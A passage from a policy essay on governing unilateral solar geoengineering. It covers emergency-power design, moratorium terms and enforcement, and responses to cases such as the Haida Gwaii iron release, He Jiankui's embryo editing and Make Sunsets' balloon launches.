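| Fossil-fuel companies | Lobbying documents that cite the cooling as a reason for delay | Public disclosure of lobbying, and no role for these companies in the programme |

The comparison needs a baseline that nobody can change later. Emissions rise and fall for many reasons, including the price of solar panels, so a drop from one year to the next doesn't prove that governments have kept up their efforts. Outsiders should record each government's targets and budgets as they stood before the announcement, then watch for departures from them.

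Slower cuts would also make the programme harder to end. Suppose planned emission cuts would limit further warming to 0.3°C over twenty years, and weaker cuts would let it reach 0.5°C. A programme that holds temperatures steady would mask 0.3°C of warming in the first case and 0.5°C in the second. Only the second exceeds the 0.4°C threshold for termination shock.

For the same reason, a link between cooling and emission cuts has to apply while the programme is growing. A government could promise to stop injecting if it missed its targets, but nobody would believe that promise once the programme was large, because stopping would cause the shock. A rule that allows no further increase in cooling until the cuts have happened is easier to believe and safer to enforce. Insurers do something similar when they require smoke alarms before cover begins, instead of cancelling the policy during a fire.

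The most visible danger for the heatwave government is that money and attention could go to aircraft instead of cooling centres and the grid, which would show in its budget within a year. Its emissions may matter less than those of the United States and China, which could treat the injections as a reason to cut emissions more slowly. The government can't prevent that by itself, because its rules don't bind them.

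The government does have some leverage, though. The large emitters may not want another country choosing the world's temperature, so the government could offer to delay or limit its injections if they cut emissions faster. They may well call this blackmail. The offer is worth most before the first flight, so the government has a selfish reason to negotiate while it builds its fleet.

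## Set the conditions for an authorised emergency use

If the heatwave government does negotiate, the negotiators will have to settle who could approve an emergency programme and on what terms. People who write constitutions have long faced a similar problem. A state sometimes has to act faster than its normal laws allow, but the leader who wants extra powers should not be the one who decides whether to grant them.

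### Separate the declaration from the action

In a crisis, the Senate of the Roman Republic could ask the two consuls who headed the government to appoint a dictator with wide military and police powers. A consul could not appoint himself, so he had good reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator could serve for at most six months and relied on the Senate for money. Ackerman (2004), a legal scholar who designed an emergency constitution after the September 11 attacks, counts about ninety dictators in three hundred years, none of whom broke the time limit.

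Corbett (2022) points out in *The Climate Emergency and Solar Geoengineering* that the invasions and revolts that Rome faced usually came with warm weather and were over by winter. Modern emergencies often have no such clear end, so someone has to keep checking whether they continue.

Corbett, drawing largely on Ferejohn and Pasquino's *The Law of the Exception* (2004), divides emergency government into four jobs: establishing that an emergency exists, authorising particular powers, using them, and monitoring their use. Ideally, the legislature does the first two, the executive does the third, and the legislature and courts share the fourth. In practice, monitoring falls almost entirely to judges, who tend to defer to governments on national security. A government that deploys aerosols unilaterally does the first three jobs itself and leaves nobody with the authority to monitor it.

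### Make each renewal harder

Even a properly declared emergency can last too long. Under the German rules that Ackerman describes, a "state of defense" continues until both houses of parliament vote to end it, so doing nothing prolongs it. He proposes instead that an emergency should expire unless legislators renew it, and that each renewal should need a larger majority. The last column below shows what this would mean for a government with 55 of 100 seats, if all its own members vote for renewal.

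| Period | Approval needed | Votes needed from the 45 opposition members |
|---|---|---|
| First week, or two if the legislature is not sitting | None | 0 |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority | 0 |
| Next two months | 60% | 5 |
| Next two months | 70% | 15 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 25 |

After six or seven months, the government would need support from more than half of the opposition. Ackerman expects leaders who know this to use their powers more cautiously. Opposition members would also hold most seats on the oversight committees, with access to all documents, and would lead a public inquiry afterwards.

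Ackerman acknowledges that officials might use such elaborate procedures for moderate crises. He still prefers them to leaving everything to the courts, which may take decades to correct a bad decision.

His scheme has the same flaw as Weitzman's assembly when applied to a large aerosol programme, because a minority, here 21% of the votes, could force a sudden stop. Requiring rising majorities only for increases in cooling would avoid this, but the programme could stay at its existing size indefinitely.

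### Break the law openly and ask afterwards

Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, doubts that legal limits restrain governments much in a crisis, and fears that emergency powers will spread into ordinary law. He cites an account of this happening in Ireland, where police stretched powers meant for fighting terrorism. The public and the courts accepted this, and police began using the powers against ordinary criminals. The legislature then wrote them into the criminal law.

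Gross would therefore keep the ordinary prohibitions intact. An official who believes that an emergency requires breaking one must do so openly and let the public judge afterwards. His example is a police force that tortures a suspect to find a bomb in a shopping centre. The public could demand resignations and prosecutions, or its representatives could pass a law protecting the officers. Officials cannot know the verdict in advance, and Gross argues that this uncertainty makes acting illegally riskier for them. He also distinguishes whether an act works best from whether it wrongs anyone, so an official may have to make amends even for a necessary act.

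Ackerman replies that officials who treat lawlessness as a virtue may stir up more panic and establish permanent arbitrary rule. Relying on voters' judgement is also a problem with aerosols, because the heatwave government would answer only to its own voters, who hope to benefit from the cooling. A neighbouring country that lost its monsoon would have no vote. By the time voters gave their verdict, it might also be too late to stop the programme quickly.

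Gross's demand for candour is still useful. A government that acts without authority should admit it, publish its reasons and accept liability, rather than claim that necessity made the action lawful.

### What governments do with emergency powers

About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions, so their effects can be compared across countries. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and classed 115, about 13%, as unlawful. Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to break their constitutions, and political turmoil led to unlawful emergencies more often than natural disasters did.

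Unlawful declarations were more likely where a second legislative chamber had to approve them, so extra safeguards did not always go with better behaviour. A government that expects to lose the vote may ignore the requirement, though having more rules also gives governments more rules to break. Among emergencies declared in response to domestic events, Bjørnskov and colleagues also found more unlawful ones in countries whose constitutions list more grounds for declaring an emergency. This suggests that an authorisation for aerosols should name a few specific triggers.

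In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) report that unlawful emergencies during the Covid-19 pandemic were substantially more likely among democracies. The risk was also higher in countries with better rule of law and in those with more permissive emergency provisions. A good legal record is therefore not enough reason to trust a government with loosely defined powers.

*Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) studied natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. Allowing for the number of people affected, it found more deaths where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers, although a common argument for these powers is that they save lives. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. The correlation doesn't prove this, since countries that handle disasters badly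 may also be more likely to give their leaders wide powers. But it gives outsiders a reason to doubt a government that says it could save more people if others removed its limits.

Rules can still be useful. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found signs that constitutions constrain even governments that took power in a military coup.

### How medicine uses unproven treatments

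Medicine has a more detailed model for trying a risky remedy in an emergency. In August 2014, when Ebola was spreading through West Africa and had no proven treatment, an ethics panel convened by the World Health Organization agreed that doctors could offer unproven drugs under certain conditions. The organisation set out those conditions more fully in guidance in 2016.

Under that guidance, doctors may use an unproven treatment outside a trial only if no proven one exists and they cannot start a trial immediately. The treatment must have support from at least laboratory or animal data, and a qualified scientific committee must judge that its likely benefits outweigh its risks. National authorities and an ethics committee must approve its use. Doctors must have enough resources to limit the risks and must obtain the patient's consent. They must monitor the results and share them promptly,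 and emergency use must not delay proper trials.

The United States used a similar approach during the pandemic. On 28 March 2020, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised doctors to give hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, to some hospital patients with Covid-19 who could not join a trial. The law required a reasonable belief that the drug "may be effective" and that its benefits outweighed its risks, with no adequate approved alternative available. The supporting evidence was mostly laboratory work and small case reports. The health secretary declared the emergency and the FDA authorised the drug, but both answered to President Trump, who had been promoting it, so the two roles were less separate than they looked.

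In early June, the British RECOVERY trial reported that 25.7% of patients given the drug had died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of those given usual care. The difference could have been due to chance, but the trial had thousands of patients, enough to make a large benefit very unlikely. The FDA withdrew the authorisation on 15 June, 79 days after granting it.

The first decision rested on weak evidence, but the mistake could be corrected because researchers kept running trials and doctors could stop prescribing the drug. A large aerosol programme would lack both advantages, since researchers would have no second Earth to use as a comparison group and stopping suddenly would be dangerous. A country also could not refuse the particles as a patient can refuse a drug.

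### Emergency rules for research

Corbett first applies emergency law to geoengineering research. Scientists justify this research by saying that governments may one day need the technology, but Corbett thinks that possibility justifies only limited, low-risk work. Countries could agree to ban research with "significant" effects on the climate or environment, and appoint a separate body to check that nobody exceeds the limit.

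Larger experiments would need permission from a group of willing states. The permission might last two years, after which the group would review the results and vote again, perhaps by supermajority. States that joined would accept the research limits and a forum for settling disputes. Corbett expects that early members would gain influence over the rules, which would encourage others to join. He suggests similar time limits could apply to the first planetary-scale deployment, but calls the longer-term plans speculation.

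Horton and others wanted researchers to drop the emergency framing. Corbett thinks a new name would not change the technology, which people still justify by citing a worsening crisis. In his view, calling it an emergency measure marks it as a last resort and makes clear that the decision is political. That is a good argument for stricter oversight, as long as nobody treats the label as proof that the emergency exists.

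### A model authorisation

The model below combines these ideas with the population-weighted voting described earlier.

| Term | Model rule | The heatwave government |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares | Other states, by three-quarters of their population-weighted votes. The state that wants to inject has no vote. | It has declared the emergency itself. |
| Evidence | Published evidence that the peril is real, that safer options are not enough, and that cooling would help in time. | Strong on the heat, but weak on the remedy, because the fleet is years away. |
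| Limits | A maximum tonnage, and fixed injection sites on both sides of the equator. | It may want more cooling, and probably needs foreign airfields. |
| Expiry | Two years after the first flight, unless the same majority renews it. | It has given a starting date but no end date. |
| Monitoring | A body that the operator neither appoints nor controls, with access to flight records. | Neighbours could track the particles, but need its permission to inspect the programme. |
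| Paying for harm | The operator pays into a fund before the first flight. | It could pay something, but perhaps not enough for a failed monsoon. |
| Winding down | A funded plan for stopping, with a second operator able to manage a gradual exit. | It would need help from a country with a suitable fleet. |

The expiry date is credible only if the tonnage limit holds cooling to 0.4°C or less, the threshold for termination shock, even in the most responsive climate model. Because the models differ by a factor of 2.5 in how much cooling they predict per tonne, the same tonnage might cool the planet by only 0.16°C in the least responsive one.

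But a programme that small would do little for people in a heatwave, and natural variability would probably hide its effect on local temperatures. At the two-year vote, states could judge whether the particles had behaved as expected and whether the operator had obeyed the limits, but not yet whether the programme had saved lives. In medicine, expanding a treatment would normally require better evidence than this, so renewal should not automatically allow more cooling.

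Compensation has a similar problem, because a neighbour could rarely prove that the injections caused a particular drought. The fund could instead pay whenever rainfall fell below an agreed level, whatever the cause. If the monsoon normally fails once in ten years and the injections raised that to twice in ten years, half of the payments would cover droughts that would have happened anyway. Despite the operator's objections, it is fairer for the operator to bear that cost, having chosen to run the programme, than for farmers to go unpaid because nobody can identify the cause.

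### When nobody has authority over everyone affected

The model fails at its first step because no existing body can make the declaration on behalf of everyone affected. Even if 80% of the heatwave government's parliament voted for it, none of those legislators would answer to people in neighbouring countries. Ackerman accepts that his rising majorities may do less to protect groups with little weight in domestic politics, a problem that also applies to foreigners, who have no vote.

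The UN Security Council comes closest to having the necessary power. Corbett thinks it could plausibly treat climate change as a threat to peace and make binding rules for geoengineering. But rivalry between its permanent members makes sustained leadership unlikely, and the United States and China could each veto any limit on their own programmes.

A smaller intervention might avoid part of the problem. Corbett thinks the law of necessity might justify releasing aerosols to cool an area the size of Los Angeles during a severe heatwave, because the danger is immediate. But the release could still alter the climate elsewhere, and if many countries tried it at once, their programmes would probably interfere with one another.

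The voluntary group that Corbett proposes for research is more realistic than a new world authority, and the heatwave government could form one with its neighbours. The members could agree on the limits, appoint the monitors and decide together whether to renew. They could not bind or speak for countries outside the group, so their approval would justify at most a small programme that they could stop safely. If the government says it had nobody to ask, it should have to show that it proposed the terms to its neighbours, and publish their answers.

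## Design a moratorium that holds

Even if no body can authorise an emergency programme on behalf of everyone it affects, states can agree to a moratorium on starting one. Unlike a ban, which is meant to be permanent, a moratorium suspends an activity for a set time or until stated conditions are met. In *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, Herzog and Parson (2016) found eighteen proposals for a moratorium on geoengineering, most of which did not explain what the pause would achieve or how. To work that out, they studied twelve moratoria on other subjects, from whaling to human cloning.

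### Decide what the delay is for

Some moratoria allow time to study a risk and find ways to control it. Others arise from moral conflicts. Opponents of research on human embryos wanted it stopped however safe it was, and a suspension was a partial victory for them. A moratorium can also stop negotiators from seizing an advantage while they talk, as when states with rival claims to Antarctica agreed to set those claims aside.

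A moratorium's design depends on its purpose. If it is meant to reduce uncertainty about a risk, it has to leave room for studies of that risk, while a moratorium meant to protect negotiations has to cover provocative acts, even physically harmless ones. Herzog and Parson's examples of such acts are a state declaring a broad right to use geoengineering or hiding what it can do. A moratorium against unilateral deployment needs to serve both purposes, because even a small programme could start a crisis.

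The European Union's moratorium on genetically modified crops shows what can happen when nobody states a moratorium's purpose. In 1999, twelve member states said they would block new approvals until the rules on risk assessment and labelling were stricter. The EU officially denied that a moratorium existed, which made it harder to use the delay to settle the disputed risks, and many opponents distrusted the expert body anyway. Approvals resumed in 2004, but several countries kept blocking cultivation on their own territory.

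### Set the limits by effect

Parson and Keith (2013) proposed two limits for solar geoengineering in *End the Deadlock on Governance of Geoengineering Research*, both based on how much a project changes the Earth's energy balance, averaged over the globe and the year. Scientists would promise not to carry out any project above about 0.01 watts per square metre, and governments would promise not to conduct, fund or allow one. Valuable research below about a millionth of a watt per square metre could go ahead, but researchers would have to announce their plans in a public registry, publish their results and follow the same safety rules wherever they worked.

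These limits can be converted roughly into tonnes of sulfur dioxide. In the climate models described earlier, 20 million tonnes a year changed the energy balance by 0.8 to 2 watts. If the effect is proportional to the amount released, the upper limit is about 100,000 to 250,000 tonnes a year and the lower one about 10 to 25 tonnes. Cooling the planet by a tenth of a degree would take 0.8 to 1.6 million tonnes a year, at least three times the upper limit. The start-up Make Sunsets has reported releasing about 0.1 tonnes, which is at most 1% of the lower limit.

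A limit based on environmental effect avoids the need to judge motives. Parson and Keith note that fish farms, sewage outfalls and single aircraft flights can disturb the environment more than some proposed experiments. A rule that applied only to "geoengineering research" would tempt scientists to claim another purpose. But an exemption based only on size would let Make Sunsets continue, so it should also require registration and scientific review.

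The upper limit is 10,000 times the lower one, and the proposal sets no rules for projects between the two. Parson and Keith expected such projects to have little scientific value, so they thought few people would attempt them. Our World's *Geoengineering*, an article from the United Nations University, objected that they gave no support for their claim that only the two extremes needed urgent action. The objection is stronger now that Herzog and Parson have cited a 2014 study led by Keith as evidence that tests of some methods may have to extend over hundreds or thousands of kilometres.

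Governments could exploit the gap too. If a full degree of cooling takes a hundred aircraft and 8 to 16 million tonnes a year, one aircraft would release 80,000 to 160,000 tonnes a year, possibly without reaching the upper limit. A government could therefore begin a programme with one aircraft and truthfully say it was respecting the moratorium. A safer moratorium would suspend everything above the lower limit except individual experiments that participating states approve. If Parson and Keith are right that few scientists want to work in this range, the stricter rule would block little research.

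The wording of a limit can also become outdated. After scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, President Clinton proposed a five-year moratorium on cloning people by the same technique. New techniques later fell outside some narrowly drafted laws. But when senators proposed a broader law in 1998, drug companies and medical researchers helped defeat it because it would also have stopped useful work. Similarly, a limit on sulfur dioxide would not cover the particle that Stardust Solutions, a US-Israeli start-up, has developed. A limit on the change in the energy balance would cover any particle.

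### What happened to five attempts

The cases below differ in almost every design choice. Two are weaker than they look, because one is a decision that only invites governments to act and the other is an amendment that has not taken effect.

| Case | What it covers | Whom it binds | Condition for ending | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Two kinds of experiment | Scientists, by their own promise | Better knowledge of the hazards, or better containment | Safety rules replaced it |
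| Convention on Biological Diversity, 2010 | Geoengineering that may affect biodiversity, except some small studies | Nobody, because it is an invitation | Adequate science and effective controls | It stands, but its meaning is disputed |
| London Protocol amendment, 2013 | Ocean fertilisation, except approved research | States that accept it, once enough have done so | None | Too few states have accepted it |
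| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Some work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Researchers with US federal money | A new federal policy | The government lifted it after adopting one |
| Heritable genome editing, 2019 | Editing that would lead to a birth | States that volunteer | About five years, then notice and consultation | No global agreement followed |

The first case concerned recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments it considered most hazardous. Some researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, but they all complied. The following February, scientists, lawyers, officials and journalists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on stricter precautions for experiments with higher estimated risk. They lifted most of the moratorium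 over strong objections from a minority.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into guidelines and began revising them within months, as evidence grew that the scientists had overestimated the risks. This is the most successful case in Herzog and Parson's study. The main danger was that an organism would escape, so scientists could improve containment without doing the suspended experiments. Aerosols lack this advantage because contained experiments cannot reveal everything about a planet-wide cooling programme.

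After two laboratories made the H5N1 bird flu virus able to spread between mammals, thirty-nine influenza researchers announced a sixty-day pause in such work in January 2012. They later extended the pause, then ended it in early 2013, before most countries had adopted specific rules. Critics saw it as an exercise in self-justification. In October 2014, after safety failures at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding gain-of-function studies, which could make certain viruses more dangerous or transmissible. It expected this funding pause to last about a year.

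The pause ended two years late, in December 2017, once the government had a new system for reviewing such research, as the terms required. The dispute continued, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function work. A government can therefore meet its own condition for lifting a moratorium without satisfying the moratorium's supporters.

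Sources disagree about what the 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity prohibits. Alemanno and Sugiyama (2026), in *Regulating the Unthinkable*, call it a "hotly contested de facto moratorium". Just Security's *Why a Global “Moratorium” on Solar Radiation Management Deployment* describes it as a non-binding invitation to "consider" guidance, and says it explicitly allows certain small studies. Church (2026), a campaigner against geoengineering, argues in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* that it already rules out experiments as well as deployment.

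Just Security's reading of the decision's legal force is better, since an invitation to consider guidance does not oblige a government to follow it. The disagreement about experiments is harder to settle because the decision exempts small studies in a "controlled setting", which could mean only a laboratory or could include a carefully run outdoor test. The United States, one of the two countries best able to deploy alone, is not a party to the convention.

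In 2013, the parties to the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping waste at sea, adopted an amendment on adding nutrients to the ocean so that plankton will absorb carbon dioxide. Herzog and Parson describe the amendment as legally binding, but it takes effect only after two-thirds of the parties accept it, and by the mid-2020s only a handful of more than fifty had done so. Neither the United States nor Russia is a party to the protocol, and the amendment would not cover aerosols in the stratosphere even if it took effect.

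In 2019, a few months after a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited twins, eighteen scientists and ethicists asked governments to promise not to allow edited embryos, eggs or sperm to be used to produce a child. Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 committee, was one of them. Under their proposal, laboratory research could continue, and after about five years a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries for perhaps two years and found broad support at home. The design was careful, but no global agreement followed, and in 2025 three gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium.

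### Choose how it ends

Just Security warns that a moratorium on solar geoengineering would be hard to undo, and gives whaling as an example. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to pause commercial whaling until it had assessed whale stocks, and the pause has become a ban in practice. The commission's scientists repeatedly reported that hunters could take some species without risking extinction. Many opponents thought killing whales was wrong, so they disputed the scientists' methods and kept the pause in place. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

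A long list of conditions can have the same effect. Suppose states will lift a moratorium only when a review finds that the risks are understood, that controls are ready and that the public consents. If each finding is independent and has a 60% chance, a review will reach all three only 22% of the time. People who want a ban can therefore make one more likely by adding conditions.

A moratorium can also become permanent by accident. In 1975 the US government allowed funding for research on human embryos to resume if an ethics board reviewed each proposal. The board's charter and funding expired in 1980 and nobody renewed them, so research funding stayed blocked although no one had voted to block it. A moratorium that depends on a review body should guarantee that body's budget and name another body to take over if the first disappears.

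Herzog and Parson suggest an initial ten-year term for a geoengineering moratorium, with ten-year renewals and regular changes to the scope as scientists learn more. That term would give researchers time to make progress. States also need to decide what happens if they cannot agree on a renewal. If the moratorium lapses, any capable state can go ahead, so the decision is again left to the most optimistic one. If it continues until every state agrees to end it, a single state can prolong it forever.

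One possible compromise follows the moratorium on mining in Antarctica, under which a proposal to end it starts a further five-year delay, giving states time to negotiate rules. An aerosol moratorium could continue by default but let a state withdraw after five years' notice. During that time, the other states could vote on its plan under the three-quarters rule described earlier. They would not lose a real veto, because a state can usually leave a treaty anyway. The notice period would delay an honest government little, since it could build its fleet in the meantime.

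### Watch the aircraft and the money

The upper limit is low enough to make monitoring difficult. Scientific American's *Would-Be Geoengineers Call for Research Guidelines* describes 0.01 watts per square metre as the point where instruments can barely detect a change. Nobody could prove a breach that small from temperature records. Monitors would do better to track aircraft orders, flights and particle purchases, and to sample air in the stratosphere.

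Few governments are ready to monitor compliance with a moratorium. *From moratorium to mandate*, by the Centre for Future Generations, reports that the EU cannot detect whether another state is testing technologies such as aerosol injection. It puts total EU funding for research on aerosol injection at less than €7 million over more than a decade. The €35 million tender for detection work would be a large increase, but a state can't rely on a moratorium until someone can tell whether others are obeying it.

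Enforcement in the American cases depended mainly on funding. The guidelines that followed Asilomar were not law, but every federal research agency adopted them. Most private biotechnology firms did too, hoping to avoid the stricter laws that Congress was considering. The government enforced the 2014 pause by withholding grants and could only ask privately funded researchers to join.

That method fails when someone has other funding. Stardust raised $60 million in 2025, according to the Centre for Future Generations, and wants to sell its technology to governments. Parson and Keith therefore argue that government authority must support the rules, and that governments must coordinate so projects can't move to wherever the law is weakest. States could require a licence for any release and fine those who break its terms. They could also reduce the reward for private development by refusing to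 grant patents on the technology, an option Alemanno and Sugiyama discuss.

States are harder to penalise, since no court or police force can reliably do it. Members could agree in advance to withhold aircraft parts, fuel and the use of airfields, all of which a large programme would need every week, from any government that deploys during the moratorium. A penalty agreed in advance is also more credible than one negotiated during a crisis.

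### Moratorium or permanent non-use

The most active campaign in 2026 proposes an international non-use agreement, which would be stronger than a moratorium. Governments would promise never to deploy solar geoengineering. They would also ban outdoor experiments, refuse patents and stop funding the technology's development. According to the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Precaution Means Non-Use* (2026), more than 600 academics support this position.

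African environment ministers have also backed non-use in a series of decisions. The Centre for Future Generations counts three calls for it from African states since 2023, which Pacific island nations have echoed. Many of these countries are highly exposed to climate change. Anyone who says deployment would benefit the most vulnerable has to explain why so many of their governments oppose it.

In its *Council conclusions on EU energy and climate diplomacy* (2026), approved on 21 April, the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deploying solar geoengineering and for close monitoring of initiatives (paragraph 39). It left the governance of research for further discussion. The text gives no size limit, duration, condition for lifting or penalty, so most of the moratorium still has to be designed.

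The two camps have already interpreted the moratorium differently. The Centre for Future Generations insists that a moratorium on deployment must not extend to research, because governments will need independent evidence. Church welcomes the Council's caution but wants the EU to support non-use. She says a moratorium that still allows outdoor experiments is a "Trojan horse", because the experiments could make the technology seem normal and lead step by step to deployment.

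Both sides can cite the UN Environment Programme's working paper of 12 May 2026. According to SRM360, the paper found that current science does not support the technology as a viable response, but called for further research. Church thinks the programme did not follow its own reasoning through, since the paper describes how little small outdoor experiments can reveal.

Kwesi Quagraine, a researcher at the University of Cape Coast whose work the paper cites, argued in a reaction published by SRM360 that the paper's subtitle confuses insufficient evidence to justify deployment with evidence that the technology is not viable. More research could justify lifting a moratorium based on insufficient evidence, but states have little reason to plan for lifting one if the evidence shows that the technology cannot work acceptably.

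A permanent non-use agreement is simple. It would set no conditions for deployment, so no government could claim that an emergency had met them. But a permanent promise is hard to keep if circumstances change enough, and a frightened government that broke it would have no agreed limits or monitors to fall back on. A moratorium that could be lifted only under strict conditions would restrain deployment now and still leave rules for a government that later wants to act. Its supporters would have to accept that it might never be lifted.

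### Whether it restrains only the careful

A Just Security article opposes an international moratorium even though it considers deployment premature. It predicts that a moratorium would restrain only responsible states and scientists, because a state that wants to keep its options open would demand weak terms, stay out or cheat.

This objection has some historical support. In 2012, two years after the biodiversity decision, a private project spread iron over the ocean off western Canada, and Parson and Keith found that it had broken no international law. Compliance with Asilomar was perfect, but the scientists involved were a fairly close-knit group, and many depended on the same funders. Herzog and Parson expect shared norms to work less well in geoengineering, where the researchers are more varied, and conclude that governments would probably have to take part.

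But restraining careful states is still useful, because they make mistakes too. In the earlier example of four states, each had a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead with a harmful project. Suppose three of them still have that 16% chance and the fourth is reckless, with a 40% chance. If all four are free to act, at least one goes ahead 64% of the time. A moratorium that only the three careful states obey reduces this to 40%, which is the risk from the reckless state alone.

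Cautious governments can also make it harder for a reckless one to act, since it may need their airfields, aircraft parts or money. Private companies depend on governments even more. Church reports that Stardust gave up its plan to begin outdoor experiments in spring 2026 and said it would test only with a government that set the rules. A firm that hopes to sell to governments has commercial reasons to say this, so the statement is weak evidence of good intentions. It is better evidence that what governments will accept can restrain a company even when no treaty binds it.

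The objection is stronger where the suspended work would protect people from reckless actors. Some virologists complained that the 2014 pause was holding up work on influenza vaccines and efforts against MERS. Deploying aerosols would not protect a country from someone else's aerosols in this way, but research into detecting them might, which is a good reason to exempt that research.

Just Security also warns that a moratorium would discourage research. Overall funding for solar geoengineering research has nevertheless risen since 2010, from about $35 million in 2010–14 to over $110 million in 2020–24, according to a UN Environment Programme brief. Most of that research was modelling and conceptual work, so the 2010 decision may have discouraged outdoor experiments. Funding might also have grown faster without the decision.

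A Just Security article proposes that states, funders and scientists individually declare deployment premature, instead of negotiating a moratorium. They could start immediately, without years of argument over terms. They would also avoid the question of when deployment stops being premature, which the article counts as an advantage. But the heatwave government could then announce that deployment was no longer premature. If it had joined a moratorium that required five years' notice, its neighbours could object that it had given them only six months.

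## Respond when someone has already gone ahead

Even if the neighbours get six months' notice and object, the aircraft may still take off. Nobody has yet had to respond to a full-scale cooling programme, but people have gone ahead alone on a smaller scale, and what happened to them gives some idea of which responses work.

### Iron off Haida Gwaii

In July 2012 the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation put about 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the Pacific, some 300 km west of the Canadian islands of Haida Gwaii. Iron makes plankton grow, and the company hoped the plankton would feed young salmon and absorb carbon dioxide, for which it could sell credits. It claimed the project was urgent because local salmon runs had declined. The village of Old Massett, which depended on the salmon, lent the project about C$2.5 million.

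The villagers knew of it as a salmon project. The company said several federal departments also knew about it, but Canada's environment minister said his department had not approved it. The US ocean agency had lent buoys and later complained that the company had misled it. The public found out in October, three months afterwards, when the campaign group ETC alerted the *Guardian*. Satellite images appeared to show a plankton bloom of up to 10,000 square kilometres.

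Within weeks, parties to the treaties on dumping at sea expressed "grave concern". Canadian investigators searched the company's offices the following March, but no charges became public. The company removed Russ George, the businessman behind the release. The main legal result was the 2013 amendment on ocean fertilisation, which is still not in force. Supporters claimed success after large salmon catches in 2013, though nobody could separate the iron's effect from natural variation.

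No comparable release without permission has come to light since. In 2017 a group with links to the project sought a permit for a smaller release off Chile. Marine scientists there objected, but asking first was an improvement. The amendment can't explain much of this change because it doesn't bind anyone yet, and investors may just have lost interest. Several US start-ups had once hoped to sell carbon credits from adding iron to the ocean, according to *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering*, a February 2026 Deutsche Welle article published by LatestLY.

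### He Jiankui's edited embryos

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. The edit was meant to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The father had HIV, and He said he wanted to spare such families infection and stigma. This was a weak case for urgency, because clinics could already stop a father from passing on the virus by washing his sperm, as He's own team did.

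He Jiankui had told several American scientists about his plans. When the Nobel laureate Craig Mello heard of the pregnancy that April, he replied that He Jiankui was risking the child's health and asked not to hear any more about it. None of these scientists raised the alarm publicly. A reporter at *MIT Technology Review* found documents in a Chinese register of clinical trials and published the story on 25 November, and He Jiankui released his own videos the same day.

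The authorities opened inquiries at once, and within four days China's science ministry ordered He to stop. His university dismissed him in January. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. From March 2021, Chinese criminal law specifically covered implanting edited embryos. None of this could undo the edits, and a third child was born in 2019 from a pregnancy that had already begun.

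The punishment probably deterred others from attempting births. The biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, but Russia's health ministry called the idea premature and he has announced no pregnancy. But interest in the technique continued. He Jiankui returned to gene-editing research after his release in 2022, and by late 2025 a US start-up called Preventive had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be safe.

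### Make Sunsets

Make Sunsets began releasing balloons of sulfur dioxide over the Mexican state of Baja California Sur in 2022. Biermann (2023), a political scientist who opposes the technology, noted that the company claimed two flights that year and planned at least three more for January, each carrying 10 to 500 grams. Its co-founder Luke Iseman told *MIT Technology Review* that it was "morally wrong" not to act. But 500 grams is too little to relieve any emergency, so urgency could at most justify the flights as publicity.

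The company launched its balloons without notifying Mexico's government or the surrounding communities or getting their consent, according to *La experimentación con geoingeniería solar no será permitida en México* (2023), a statement from Conacyt, the national science council. The flights took no effort to detect because the company advertised them. But it couldn't say what they had achieved, since it had neither tracked nor recovered the balloons.

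On 12 January 2023, Grupo ETC's *Parar empresa estadounidense que experimenta con geoingeniería solar en México* (2023) called on the authorities to stop the company. The next day, the government announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments. De la Garza's *Why a Startup's Controversial Experiments to Cool the Earth Are on Pause* (2023) reported that the company had halted its launches in Mexico. The company then moved to Nevada and California, according to Poulin's *Experiments, Entrepreneurship, and Community Pushback*.

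Mexico announced a ban on solar geoengineering but had still not finalised any regulations, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Frequent Questions*, last updated in August 2026. People often say that the ban took effect, and the EPA made the same mistake. Inside Climate News' *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters* records that the agency claimed Mexico had banned the company and had to correct the claim. So the announcement stopped the launches in Mexico without any new rule, but the company could resume them by crossing a border.

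The American response has been slower. Officials noticed the balloons in 2023, but the EPA (2025) demanded information only in April 2025, after Make Sunsets had made more than 124 releases. Launches continued until at least February 2026. EPA head Lee Zeldin told reporters that a big release would more clearly risk breaking federal clean-air law than one balloon carrying a little sulfur dioxide. The Lion's *‘Terrible idea’* quotes him as saying that the company is the only entity releasing anything and is doing "almost none of it".

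Exposure did not end the company's funding either. Michigan Public (2024) reported that it had raised more than $1.2 million by April 2024. The company's own unaudited figures, reported in Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026), show that October 2026 was its first profitable month and that it had $527,318 in cash on 1 December, enough for 13 months. Green Prophet found no federal order to shut the company down, but November's revenue was only $10,328, so weak demand may stop Make Sunsets before any regulator does.

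### Stardust

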